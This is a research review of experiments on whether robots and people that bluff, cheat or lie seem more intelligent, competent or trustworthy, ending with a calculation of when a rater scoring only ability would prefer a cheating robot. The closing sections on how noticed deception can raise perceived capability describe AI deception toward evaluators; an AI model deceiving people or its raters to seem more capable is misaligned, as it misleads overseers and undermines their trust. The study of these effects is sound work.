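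The robot constantly estimated how much it and the player would gain from going to each tower. When their interests conflicted sharply enough, it picked the two best targets for itself, pretended to attack the one the player would most want to defend, and went for the other. De Oliveira and colleagues programmed two kinds of feint, one in which the robot kept a constant speed and changed direction late, and one in which it turned sharply and accelerated. They randomly assigned 78 people to three groups of 26, which played against a robot that used the first feint, the second, or neither.

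Players noticed the feints, agreeing much more strongly that "the robot did some feints" when it had done so (p < 0.001). Agreement that "the robot wanted to win" also differed between groups (p = 0.02) and was higher in the two whose robots feinted. The association between group and agreement was fairly weak for this statement, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the statement about feints.

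De Oliveira and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that deception helps people see a robot as a rational agent. But people who think a robot wants to win are attributing agency to it, which is different from perceiving it as intelligent.

The robots also differed in how often they won. Most players beat the robot that never feinted, while the robot with constant-speed feints won about half its games and the one that accelerated won most of them. Players who beat a robot easily have some reason to doubt that it was trying. De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the basic version may have been too easy for some people.

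Winning may not fully explain how players saw the robots. The accelerating robot won more often than the constant-speed robot, yet players did not agree noticeably more that it wanted to win (p = 0.73). However, most players in both groups agreed that their robot wanted to win, which left little room for a difference.

### The Turkish ice cream robot

Turkish ice cream vendors are known for offering customers a cone on a long rod and repeatedly whisking it away. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same with a toy cone. It tracked the customer's hand and dodged it with tricks such as bouncing the cone sideways, twisting it away at the last moment or swinging it in a large arc, then held the cone out again.

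The experiment was better controlled than most. Kim and colleagues analyzed data from 90 people, each of whom received the cone once with the tricks and once without, in random order. The researchers had not told them to expect deception. After each handover, participants filled in the MDMT trust questionnaire.

The tricks raised the robot's competence score (p about 0.02) and lowered its reliability score (p < 0.001). The published test results imply that competence rose by about 0.25 standard deviations of the individual changes in score, while reliability fell by about 1. Both scores belong to performance trust, so averaging them would have shown only a loss. The scores for ethics, transparency and benevolence also fell.

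The gain in competence is small and uncertain. Kim and colleagues used 13 measures, and a p-value of 0.02 would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. They also divided people into three groups, whose robots performed short, medium or long routines, and the gain was not significant in any group. This is only weak evidence against a gain, because with about 30 people in each group, a gain of this size would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

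A larger problem is that the deceptive robot had more chances to show its abilities. Dodging a moving hand takes speed, coordination and good tracking, whereas the honest robot only held out a cone. People might have given similar competence scores to a robot that teased no one but performed an equally fast and elaborate dance before handing over the cone.

People also felt much less competent when the robot tricked them. Kim and colleagues suggest that people in such encounters judge the robot's competence relative to their own, so that it looked skillful partly because they kept failing to grab the cone. If so, the effect might not carry over to deception where the person and the robot aren't competing.

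### Would a clumsy lie have the same effect?

The robots in the experiments above deceived people skillfully, so it is hard to know whether people are impressed by the skill or by discovering that a machine has tried to deceive them. Testing a robot that lies badly would help to separate the two.

Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboLeaks*, propose an experiment in which a robot with an animated face would guide students through Mastermind, a code-breaking game. They have not reported any results. In two of the three groups, the robot would sometimes lie by praising bad guesses. It would lie smoothly to one group and show signs of discomfort while lying to the other, such as blinking 50% more often, speaking in a slightly higher voice and hesitating. The third group would get accurate feedback.

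They predict that the uncomfortable liar will seem more humanlike and more intentional than the other two robots, and that people will trust it more than the smooth liar. Their plan doesn't include a separate rating of intelligence, which would be worth adding. If people rated the uncomfortable robot as more intelligent than the honest one, skill at lying could not be the reason.

### What the review's total conceals

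The systematic review by Esposito and colleagues covers 16 studies with 2,663 participants, but 1,565 of them were in a single study about trust and blame. The smallest studies had 14 participants. The reviewers decided against a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results into one estimate, because the studies measured such different outcomes.

Little of the reviewed evidence bears on whether bluffing makes a robot seem intelligent. Four of the 16 studies used misleading movements (Terada and Ito, Dragan and colleagues, de Oliveira and colleagues, and Ayub and colleagues), and only two of those report ratings of intelligence. The bottle game had 12 players and found a gain that was not significant. In the experiment by Ayub and colleagues, 30 people rated the robot, but nobody rated an honest one. The reviewers' statement that deceptive movement increased perceived intelligence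 is based on these 42 people.

The review does not include Gray and Breazeal's experiment, which more strongly supports the idea that a robot's standing rises when people discover its trick, and it predates the ice cream robot study. Adding both would strengthen the case that people see skill in a good trick, but neither study reports a rating of general intelligence.

### A successful bluff is also a success

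In all of these games, a successful bluff also helps the robot do well. The arm gets the bottle, the wheeled robot reaches a tower and the vendor keeps the cone. People may then rate the robot highly because it succeeded, and might have done the same if it had succeeded honestly. Similarly, a professional who loses to a poker program and admires its bluffing may be responding to the bluffs or to the loss, so such praise is anecdotal evidence at best.

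One could object that this separation is artificial, because bluffing well is part of playing poker well. A person who raises their estimate of a program's poker skill after a good bluff is not making a mistake. But the bluff doesn't show that the program is more intelligent in general or would be good at anything else. An experimenter who wants to know whether people draw that broader conclusion has to ask about abilities the game does not test.

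The experimenter also has to vary bluffing and winning separately. In the bottle game, one robot could bluff, and another could reach directly but move fast enough to win just as often. Each robot would also lose some games, including some in which the player sees through the bluff. If people rated the two robots equally when they won, the ratings would reflect winning. If people rated the bluffing robot higher even when it lost, the attempt to deceive would itself be making the robot seem more capable.

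## Do people think human cheats and liars are more competent?

Psychologists have studied human cheats and liars with larger samples than most of the robot experiments, and have usually compared them with an honest person. They mostly find that people think someone less competent after learning of that person's dishonesty. The main exception is work in which people expect dishonesty to help.

Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, set out three rival predictions about what happens when observers learn that someone has behaved immorally. Suppose an accountant turns out to have stolen from a shop:

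- On the "evil genius" prediction, the accountant will seem more competent, because people who don't worry about harming others can pursue their goals more single-mindedly.
- On the "inept sinner" prediction, which Stellar and Willer favor, the accountant will seem less competent, because the theft suggests a poor grasp of other people and of social rules.
- On the "decoupling" prediction, the theft will make no difference, because stealing has nothing to do with bookkeeping.

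These predictions are about wrongdoing in general, not just deception. Stellar and Willer's experiments included cheating and spreading a false rumor, but also neglecting a parent and keeping money that someone else might have expected to share.

### What people say, and how they rate wrongdoers

When asked directly, most people say competence should be judged separately from morality. In a pilot survey, Stellar and Willer described a doctor, a waiter and an engineer to 98 people and asked which facts would help them judge each man's competence at his job. The facts included his punctuality, his reviews and something immoral he had done in private. For all three men, 82% of people said the immoral act was irrelevant.

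People did not follow this principle when they rated specific people. In the first experiment, students read about a researcher, an investment banker and a teacher, all moderately good at their jobs, and predicted how well each would do in future. About 20 minutes later, they rated the same people again after also reading about something good or bad each had done outside work. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a bad act and rose by 0.37 after a good one.

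Any bad news might have had this effect, so the next experiment included people with shortcomings unrelated to morality, such as failing to learn to swim. Students rated wrongdoers well below these people. As Stellar and Willer acknowledge, though, neglecting a parent is also worse news than being unable to swim, so part of the gap may reflect how bad the news was.

Stellar and Willer recruited 1,567 people for their six numbered studies, the first of which consisted of two experiments.

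| Study | People recruited | Wrongdoer | Comparison | Average competence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 98 | Stole, neglected a parent or was unfaithful | Same person, before the news | Fell by 1.17 (scale 0–10) |
| 1b | 490 | Did the same things | Failed to learn a skill | 4.57 against 6.29 (0–10) |
| 2 | 155 | Cheated on a laboratory task | Nothing known | 4.13 against 5.14 (1–7) |
| 3 | 207 | Took charity money, neglected a dog or spread a false rumor | Did something good | 3.13 against 5.34 (1–7) |
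| 4 | 210 | Kept all the money in a game | Shared it equally | 5.23 against 8.16 (1–10) |
| 5 | 199 | Coworkers rated his morality low | Coworkers rated it high | 5.28 against 6.27 (1–10) |
| 6 | 208 | Coworkers rated his morality low | Coworkers rated it high | 5.56 against 6.44 (1–10) |

The gaps in Studies 3 and 4 are especially large, but they overstate the penalty for behaving badly because both studies compared wrongdoers with people who had behaved well. In Study 3, a rating of 4 meant about average competence. Wrongdoers scored 0.87 points below that and people who had done something good scored 1.34 points above it, so more than half of the gap may have come from the good deeds.

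### A cheat whom other people noticed

Study 2 is the closest of these experiments to the ones with cheating robots. Students, nearly all of them women, each received a packet about a man who had supposedly taken part in an earlier experiment with prize money at stake. Every packet contained the same few facts about him and the same personality ratings from two other participants, and only those two participants' comments differed.

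In one version, both commented that he had cheated on the main task without the experimenter noticing and should not be allowed to win. In another, they commented that the experimenter had accidentally given him the answers and that he had pointed this out without looking at them. In the third, they made no comments.

The students rated the cheat's competence as a student and as an employee at 4.13 out of 7, compared with 5.18 for the honest man and 5.14 for the man they knew nothing about (effect size 1.13 for the cheat against the unknown man). A broader rating of how competent and capable he was also fell, from 6.74 to 5.64 out of 10 (d = 0.75). The students rated the honest man about as competent as the unknown man. The differences remained when Stellar and Willer adjusted for how much the students liked each man, so dislike alone probably doesn't explain them.

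But Stellar and Willer point out that the packet gave students two other reasons to doubt the cheat's ability. He had carelessly let two people see him cheat, and he might have cheated because he couldn't do the task. Intelligence ratings did not clearly drop for the human cheat in the Battleship videos, whose opponent never saw the trick.

Stellar and Willer avoided the first problem in Study 1 by not saying whether anyone had caught the wrongdoer. The penalty still appeared, so being caught cannot be the whole explanation, but it could account for part of the penalty in Study 2.

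### Do wrongdoers seem to lack social skills?

Stellar and Willer argue that people judge cheats to be less competent because cheats seem to lack social intelligence, the ability to deal with complicated social situations. It includes understanding what others feel, adapting to them, following social norms and managing one's own reputation. Most people regard these abilities as part of being competent.

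If this is right, wrongdoing should lower ratings of social skills more than ratings of other skills. In Study 2, the students also rated how competent the man would be at six tasks. Cheating lowered their ratings for working in a team, leading a group and asking an instructor for help more than their ratings for driving, studying and handing in papers on time. In Study 3, people rated someone on 41 positive traits, and news of good or bad behavior affected ratings of the more social traits more strongly.

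Stellar and Willer use these differences to argue against a simple halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality spreads to all the others. A pure halo effect should change every rating by about the same amount. But the teamwork and leadership ratings have a simpler explanation, which is that a cheat may be a bad teammate because he cheats, however well he understands people.

In Study 4, people watched a video of a game in which one player received $10 and sent all of it to a second player. The experimenter quadrupled the money, and the second player either split the $40 or kept it. Viewers then guessed how the second player would rank among 100 people at building a tower, either alone or with three strangers. Based on their theory, Stellar and Willer expected selfishness to affect the guesses more when he worked in a group, but they found no such difference (p = 0.58).

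Study 4 also included a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor. Viewers rated the selfish player about 4 points lower on social intelligence, and each point of social intelligence was associated with a competence rating 0.9 points higher. Multiplying these gives a competence penalty of about 3.6 points, more than the total gap of 2.9. This implies that viewers rated the selfish player about 0.7 points *more* competent than a fair player who seemed equally socially intelligent.

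That remainder was statistically significant, and the evil genius theory would predict it, but it may be an artifact. The social intelligence score partly measured competence, because it included ratings of how "intelligent" and how "sophisticated and educated" the player was.

In Study 5, people instead guessed how the man would score on separate tests of social and general intelligence. Guesses about social intelligence explained part of the penalty, but this effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant once Stellar and Willer adjusted for guesses about general intelligence. They advise caution in interpreting the result. Coworkers' ratings of the man's warmth, meaning how sociable and playful he was, did not significantly affect how competent he seemed.

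A better test of the theory is to tell people that a wrongdoer is socially intelligent and see whether the penalty disappears. Stellar and Willer did this in Study 6, registering their predictions in advance. Without information about social intelligence, people rated the immoral man 0.88 points less competent than the moral man (p = 0.02). When people were told that coworkers had rated both men as highly socially intelligent, the gap was 0.30 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

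Stellar and Willer conclude that social intelligence eliminated the penalty, but a significant gap in one condition and a nonsignificant gap in another don't show that the two gaps differ. A direct comparison of the gaps was not significant (p = 0.25). The published figures imply that the penalty shrank by 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.6, so the information may have removed most of the penalty or had no effect.

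There is also some evidence for a halo effect. In an experiment in *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, people read about a physician, a mechanic and a financial adviser. They rated the experts' knowledge, skills and effectiveness lower when the experts worked mainly for profit than when the experts mainly wanted to help. They also rated experts who had made a mistake as less moral, even though the text said the experts had examined the problem carefully. Poor social skills could explain why a selfish expert seems less able, but not why an honest mistake makes someone seem less moral.

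The penalty itself is therefore better established than the reason for it.

### Jobs in which lying looks like a skill

*Deception as competence* (Gunia and Levine, 2019) tested whether the penalty for deception depends on the job. Across six studies (two preregistered) with 1,584 participants, people expected deceivers to be competent in occupations that they associated with a "selling orientation". *Hopkins' Gunia* (Gold, 2019), a profile of Gunia, quotes the definition of that term: using "high-pressure persuasion tactics to elicit an immediate self-interested transaction."

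To find out which jobs people see this way, Gunia and Levine asked 204 people to rate 32 occupations. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, salespeople, advertisers and travel agents ranked near the top, and librarians, machine operators and chemists near the bottom. The later experiments used three jobs with a strong selling orientation (sales, investment banking and advertising) and three with a weaker one (consulting, nonprofit management and accounting).

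In one experiment, people read about Julie, who added $10 to a taxi fare on an expense claim. They rated her as more competent if she was, for example, an investment banker or salesperson than if she was an accountant or nonprofit worker. This lie costs her employer money and has nothing to do with selling. Still, the difference between jobs is hard to interpret by itself, because people may think bankers are more able than nonprofit workers whether or not they lie.

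Another experiment compared two versions of James, an employee whose boss loved sailing. In one version James pretended to love it too, and in the other he admitted that he didn't care for it. People predicted that the James who lied would do better than the honest James if he moved into sales, advertising or investment banking.

Gunia and Levine also had people watch someone play a game in which lying to another player earned the liar more money at that player's expense. Each person saw the player either lie or tell the truth, then rated how likely they would be to hire that player for each of the six jobs. Liars got higher ratings than truth-tellers for the jobs with a strong selling orientation, but lower ratings for the other jobs.

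The University of Chicago's *Why you may be prone to hiring a liar* reports that people hired deceivers more often for selling tasks even when their own money was at stake. This suggests that people's answers reflect more than familiarity with the stereotype of the dishonest salesperson.

People preferred liars for selling jobs, which contradicts the inept sinner prediction, but they still preferred honest candidates for the other jobs. Stellar and Willer's first experiment contains a hint of the same pattern. News of a misdeed lowered the investment banker's rating much less (d = 0.34) than the researcher's (d = 0.85) or the teacher's (d = 1.07). However, the three seem to have committed different misdeeds, so their jobs may not explain the difference. The banker's rating also still fell, perhaps because people think bankers are good at deception but not at wrongdoing in general.

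The ratings in these experiments were also about a particular job, so they don't show that people think liars are more intelligent in general. And people who hire a liar to sell for them expect to profit from lies that harm someone else.

Gunia and Levine suggest that companies could make deception seem less like a sign of competence in sales by describing the work as serving customers' long-term interests. If so, how competent a deceiver seems may depend on both the job and how the employer describes it.

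### Clever and clumsy wrongdoing

Observers may give people credit for wrongdoing that takes skill. In two studies in *Resurrecting the evil genius* (Motro and Sullivan, 2022), 401 people rated employees as significantly more competent when their misconduct was complex, such as hacking a computer, than when it was simple, such as stealing items from a closet. Motro and Sullivan conclude that the penalty Stellar and Willer found applies only to simple wrongdoing.

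This comparison cannot show that wrongdoing makes anyone look more competent. Hacking requires technical knowledge, and an honest employee with the same knowledge would presumably have seemed more competent too. The Turkish ice cream robot raised the same problem. To isolate the effect of dishonesty, an experimenter would have to compare the hacker with a security tester who broke into the same system with permission.

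People may also be more forgiving of wrongdoing when it is clever. *Creativity in unethical behavior attenuates condemnation and breeds social contagion* (Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino, 2017) reports six studies in which people judged creative wrongdoing less harshly than unimaginative wrongdoing, particularly when it did little direct harm. This result needs particular caution because journals have retracted other papers that Gino co-authored.

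No one appears to have tested whether people think a liar is more competent when a lie succeeds than when the same lie fails. In a simple experiment, participants would all read about the same person telling the same lie for the same reason, but the listener would believe it in one version and see through it in the other. As with the bluffing robots, the experiment would also need an honest person who gets the same result.

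### When the work depends on honesty

People expect deception to help a salesperson do the job, but they also seem to take into account that it defeats the purpose of a scientist's job. In *Moral character and competence judgments of sexual harassers and fraudsters* (Miazek, Bocian and Myslinska-Szarek, 2024), participants read a mock news article about a well-known scientist or businessman accused of either fabricating data for a research grant or sexually harassing women. Some read that he was under suspicion and others that he was guilty.

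In three of their studies, with 796, 1,496 and 496 people, readers rated the scientist as less competent if he had committed fraud than if he had harassed women. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.32 for fraud and 4.81 for harassment in the first study, 4.12 and 4.78 in the second, and 3.98 and 4.77 in the third, with effect sizes from 0.41 to 0.57. Perceived harm cannot explain the difference, because readers considered harassment more harmful than fraud in the one study that measured it.

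For the businessman, the type of offense mattered much less. Two of the studies found no significant difference. In the largest study, readers rated the fraudster slightly *more* competent than the harasser (4.09 against 3.85, d = 0.17).

Miazek and colleagues also asked readers how far they agreed with statements such as "Judgments of competence should remain separate from judgments of morality". Readers agreed more when the scientist had committed harassment, which had no direct bearing on his research (3.92 out of 7), than when he had committed fraud (3.08). Even for the harasser, the average was just below the midpoint of the scale, so separating the two judgments was less popular here than in Stellar and Willer's pilot survey. None of the articles described an honest scientist or businessman, so we can't tell from these studies how much either offense lowered perceived competence, only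 which lowered it more.

People usually rate deceivers as less competent, even for misconduct in private life. The penalty seems larger when the work depends on honest results, and it shrinks or reverses when people think deceiving is part of the task.

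## Why would noticing deception raise an estimate of intelligence?

Someone who catches a robot cheating and decides that it is intelligent has inferred first that the robot acted on purpose, and second that acting this way takes ability. Most explanations from psychologists and roboticists account for the first inference much better than the second. That fits the robot experiments, in which cheating raised attributed agency more reliably than perceived intelligence.

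### Deceiving someone seems to require a model of their mind

Deceiving someone on purpose is easier if you know what they believe and what would change their mind. Psychologists call the ability to represent other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind, and children develop it between about ages three and five. If people assume a deceiver needs this ability, a deceptive robot will seem to have a skill they may not have expected in a machine.

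Observers may take deception as a sign of theory of mind, although it is weak evidence. Wagner and Arkin (2011), who developed an algorithm for deciding when a robot should deceive, note that other researchers have treated deception as a sign of theory of mind and of social intelligence. They also write that deceivers range "from insects to human beings". An insect that looks like a leaf can fool a bird without representing anything the bird believes.

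If this explanation is right, a trick should look more intelligent when it depends on what the victim can see. The Battleship robot hid its trick from its opponent, whereas the rock-paper-scissors robot cheated in plain sight, which takes no insight into anyone's beliefs. Only the Battleship robot's trick raised its intelligence ratings, as the explanation predicts, but the experiments differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. A direct test would have the same robot make the same illegal move in and out of its opponent's view.

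### Will people say that a machine meant to deceive?

The explanation also requires people to accept that a machine can intend to deceive. To test this, Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie*, recruited 399 people online and analyzed the answers of 333. Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who tells a guest asking for the manager that she isn't in the hotel. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. Ken was an experienced employee in some versions and an advanced AI-driven robot in others. In some versions the manager had just left without Ken knowing, so the statement was accidentally true.

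| Share of readers who said that Ken... | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

According to Kneer's published regression, readers attributed an intention to deceive to the robot about as often as to the human when the statement was false. When the statement was accidentally true, they attributed it to the robot less often than to the human (p < 0.001), but a large majority still did so. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

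However, the story had already told readers that Ken "knows" the manager's routine, "thinks" she is in her office and, in the robot version, can make decisions. The experiment therefore shows that people will attribute deceptive intentions to a machine described as having beliefs, not that they infer beliefs from deceptive behavior. Kneer also did not ask how intelligent Ken seemed.

Whether people ascribe intentions to AI also depends on the context. Kneer cites an experiment in which people accepted that a painting by an AI system could be art, but were unwilling to say that the system had wanted to make a painting or had made one intentionally.

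Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes a live experiment in which a robot called Robovie misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. The students had to work out for themselves whether the robot was lying, since the false count could easily have been a counting error. Most of them argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though as a group they held it less accountable than a human and more accountable than a vending machine.

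### Harmful acts seem more intentional

People may call a cheating robot's behavior intentional partly because they disapprove of it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. The chairman hears that a profitable program will also harm the environment, says he doesn't care at all about the environment, and approves the program. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

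In the harm version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% in the help version said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference among 42 people who read about a lieutenant whose order either put soldiers in the line of fire or took them out of it. Across both experiments, people assigned a lot of blame for the harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) but little praise for the help (1.4). Those who assigned more praise or blame were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggests that the difference between praise and blame may explain the difference in judgments of intention.

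Ullman and colleagues found that viewers rated players who cheated at Battleship as more intentional than honest players, and they think this is in line with Knobe's finding. The two findings match only loosely, because Knobe's chairman was indifferent to a side effect, whereas a player who moves a ship out of the line of fire does it to win.

Knobe's asymmetry also gives no reason to expect higher intelligence ratings. The chairman has the same kind of information and makes the same decision in both stories, so calling the harm intentional doesn't imply that the chairman is cleverer. If disapproval alone explained people's reactions to cheating robots, people would attribute more agency to the robots but not more capability.

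### Breaking a rule can reveal more than following one

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, explain Knobe's result differently, as a reasonable conclusion from evidence. In their example, a black gown reveals little about its wearer at a graduation ceremony, where everyone is expected to wear one, but in a café it suggests an unusual belief or desire, such as wanting to look scholarly. Similarly, someone who breaks a rule must have had a reason strong enough to outweigh the reasons for following it.

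To separate rule-breaking from harm, Uttich and Lombrozo kept the harm the same and changed the rule. In one story, a program had a 25% chance of harming the environment, and did. Some readers learned that the industry standard allowed a risk of up to 45%, and others that it allowed only 5%. Across several such stories, 300 students rated the side effect as more intentional when it broke the standard, even when the standard was only a convention about the color of a product. For the environmental story alone, the difference was not significant at first, but it was in a repeat with 431 people (4.96 against 4.42 on a 7-point scale).

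In their second experiment, 96 students read about people working for a superhero or a supervillain. The students saw harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones when the superhero's staff caused them, as in Knobe's experiments. For the villain's henchmen, who were supposed to do evil, the difference disappeared and if anything reversed. The students' own moral views did not change with the setting, so moral disapproval alone cannot explain this difference between the settings.

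If people reason like this about robots, cheating could change what they believe about a robot's mind, not just how they describe it. But the argument assumes that the rule-breaker knows the rule, which people can take for granted with a company chairman but not with a robot.

*Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite of what this account seems to predict. Each participant watched a 30-second video of a large humanoid robot near a line of people or an elevator. In the line videos, the robot either joined the end or cut in, and in the elevator videos, it either kept its distance or stood too close to someone. The 122 participants included in the analysis rated the polite robot as more intentional (6.14 against 5.41 out of 7, d = 0.49) and more aware of what it was doing (5.83 against 4.88, d = 0.59). An earlier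 experiment by Korman and colleagues, which used the same videos, had a similar result.

A likely reason is that a robot that cuts in line may not have noticed the line, whereas joining the end takes some understanding of how lines work. In a preliminary study, viewers did not recognize videos of accidental rule-breaking as accidents, so it seems hard to tell from such a video whether the robot acted on purpose. Ratings of the rude robot also varied more than ratings of the polite one, which would happen if some viewers thought it cut in line deliberately and others thought it had malfunctioned.

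A robot's cheating is harder to explain as a malfunction because the apparent errors make it win. This may be why people attributed more agency to robots that cheated at games but less to one that cut in line.

### Are people especially alert to cheating?

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that humans evolved a specialized ability to detect cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Much of their evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." Most people choose wrongly. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and each card shows a bar customer's drink on one side and age on the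 other. Most then correctly turn over the cards marked "beer" and "16."

Critics point out that people also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to handle a dangerous substance, even though breaking them cheats nobody. People may therefore have a general ability to reason about what is permitted or required. Cosmides and Tooby instead attribute the success with safety rules to a second specialized ability, for avoiding hazards. Other critics argue that the bar version is easier because its wording makes clear which combination to look for.

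Litoiu and colleagues took their rock-paper-scissors results as evidence that people have a cheating detector, because players attributed the most agency to the robot that cheated to win. Yasuda and colleagues describe a rival explanation based on negativity bias. On this view, people tend to blame bad outcomes on something outside themselves, so a player who loses unfairly looks for an agent to blame.

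Neither explanation fits all the evidence. A cheating detector should also have responded to the robot that cheated to turn a loss into a tie, but players attributed less agency to that robot. Negativity bias doesn't easily explain the Battleship ratings, because the viewers had lost nothing themselves but still rated the cheats as more intentional.

Even if people have a cheating detector, it wouldn't explain why a cheat seems intelligent, because noticing a cheat quickly would be useful whether the cheat was clever or stupid.

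### Behavior that breaks expectations

People may also start to talk about a machine's mind when they can't predict its behavior any other way. *When robots appear to have a mind*, by van der Woerdt and Haselager, tested a related idea with videos of a small robot failing at seven tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. One group of viewers saw the robot drop the giraffe on the way, as if it lacked the ability. The other group saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it weren't trying.

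The 32 people who saw an apparent lack of effort attributed more agency to the robot than the 31 who saw an apparent lack of ability (2.80 against 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, p < 0.001). They also found its behavior less predictable. When van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for predictability, the difference in agency shrank but remained significant (p = 0.038). Surprise may explain part of the effect, but the researchers measured surprise and agency at the same time, so viewers may have been surprised because the robot seemed to have a will of its own.

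The robot in these videos deceived nobody, so people can evidently see agency in surprising behavior without deception. But people who attributed more agency to the robots rated them only slightly higher on competence. The correlation was 0.22, which would not be statistically significant in a sample of 63, while the correlation between agency and blame was 0.82.

Surprise, which Ullman and colleagues suspect raised the Battleship robot's intelligence rating, can't be enough on its own, since malfunctions are surprising too.

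### How a suspicious move should change a belief

These explanations suggest that people learn something about a machine from its deception. How much they should learn depends on their prior beliefs and on what else could explain the behavior. The numbers below are made up to illustrate this.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a machine can plan. The machine then makes a suspicious move, which the observer would expect from 30% of machines that can plan and 10% of machines that can't. Out of 1,000 such machines, 300 can plan, and 90 of those make the move. Of the 700 that can't plan, 70 make it. So 90 of the 160 machines that make the move can plan, and the observer's belief should rise from 30% to about 56%.

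Now suppose a common fault leads 30% of the non-planning machines to make the same move. Then 210 of those 700 machines make it, along with the same 90 that can plan. The observer's belief that the machine can plan should stay at 30%, because the move is equally likely either way. If half of the non-planning machines had the fault, the belief should fall to about 20%. The robot that cut in line may have received lower agency ratings for this reason.

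An observer is already almost certain that a human player can plan. If that belief starts at 99%, the same move raises it only to about 99.7%. But cheating can still be evidence about other things, such as whether the player could have won honestly. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the player is good at the game, and expects 10% of good players and 20% of bad ones to cheat. After seeing the player cheat, the observer should lower that 50% to about 33%.

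A robot's cheating also suggests both that it can plan, which raises the estimate of its ability, and that it may not be able to win honestly, which lowers it. When people doubt that robots can plan, the first inference may outweigh the second. This would explain why cheating raised the robot's intelligence rating in the Battleship videos but, if anything, lowered the human's. It also fits Stellar and Willer's finding that people usually judge human cheats to be less competent.

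Two other results from the Battleship experiment are harder to explain if viewers expected little of robots. Viewers rated even the honest robot as more intelligent than the honest human. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared the robot with a typical robot and the human with a typical human, so a 5 for the robot may have meant "clever for a robot". Cheating also raised the human's intentionality rating about twice as much as the robot's, although viewers presumably already knew that humans act intentionally. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09), and viewers may have been rating how deliberate the particular move was, not whether the player could act deliberately at all.

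### What should happen as people expect more of AI

The same illustrative move, three times as likely from a machine that can plan as from one that can't, has very different effects depending on the observer's starting point:

| Belief that the machine can plan, before the move | After the move | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 30% | 56% | 26 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
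| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

An observer's belief that the machine can plan grows by the largest factor when it starts near zero, but gains the most percentage points when it starts at about 37%. Someone who is nearly sure that machines can't plan will probably still blame a fault after seeing a suspicious move.

Noticing deception should raise people's estimate of a machine's capability most when they expect little of it but are open to being wrong. The effect should shrink as they come to expect capable AI. Once they assume that AI systems can plan, noticing deception may even lower their estimate, as it usually does with humans, because it suggests that the system couldn't do the task honestly.

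That shift need not happen for every ability at once. A person who assumes that an AI system can plan may still doubt that it can keep a false story consistent for weeks, and would learn something from seeing it do so. Someone familiar with chatbots' confident mistakes may also be quicker to call a false statement an error, and would then learn little from it about the system's ability to plan.

The Battleship, hotel and line-cutting experiments all date from 2022 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how regular users of capable AI systems would react. Ullman and colleagues propose a test with repeated interactions. If the effect faded in that test, people might have stopped being surprised, or they might have come to expect more of the robot. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by first asking people how likely they think it is that the system can plan, then randomly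 assigning them to see it deceive or act honestly. If the belief-updating account is right, deception should raise intelligence ratings mainly among people who were unsure whether the system could plan.

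## What does deception do to trust?

Cheating raised the Battleship robot's intelligence rating by 0.27 points, but it lowered the trustworthiness rating by 3.27, from 5.63 to 2.36 on a 7-point scale. The same viewers gave both ratings after the same trick, so trust and perceived capability can move in opposite directions.

The trustworthiness score averages ratings for fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, so it measures moral trust. Some of the drop in the score follows from what these words mean, since viewers could hardly call a player fair after watching it break the rules. Ullman and colleagues did not ask about performance trust, such as whether viewers expected the robot to play well next time.

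Viewers judged the human who cheated about as harshly. The human's score fell from 5.38 to 1.88, and the two drops did not differ significantly (p = 0.47).

Two other robots lost trust without seeming less able. The ice cream robot's reliability score fell while its competence score rose slightly. Wijnen and colleagues' robot blamed its partner for its own mistake. Trust in it was measured with a game where people hand over tokens in the hope of getting more back. According to Esposito and colleagues, people gave the robot significantly fewer tokens after the lie, but its intelligence rating did not change significantly.

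### How much would intelligence have to count?

Suppose an overseer combines the two Battleship ratings into one verdict, giving intelligence a weight of w and trustworthiness a weight of 1 − w. The cheating robot beats the honest one only if its gain outweighs its loss:

0.27 × w > 3.27 × (1 − w)

This requires w to be more than 3.27/3.54, or about 92%. With equal weights, the honest robot wins easily, by 5.29 to 3.79.

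The threshold is uncertain because the gain in intelligence is uncertain. If the true gain were 0.52 points, the top of the earlier confidence interval, the overseer would need to put 86% of the weight on intelligence. If it were 0.02 points, the weight would need to be over 99%.

Real raters may not combine the ratings like this. A hospital choosing a robot to deliver medicine might reject any robot that scored below 4 for trustworthiness, however intelligent it seemed. A rater whose instructions mention only ability should put all the weight on intelligence and prefer the robot that cheated, but dishonesty may still lower the rating, much as private misconduct did in Stellar and Willer's experiments.

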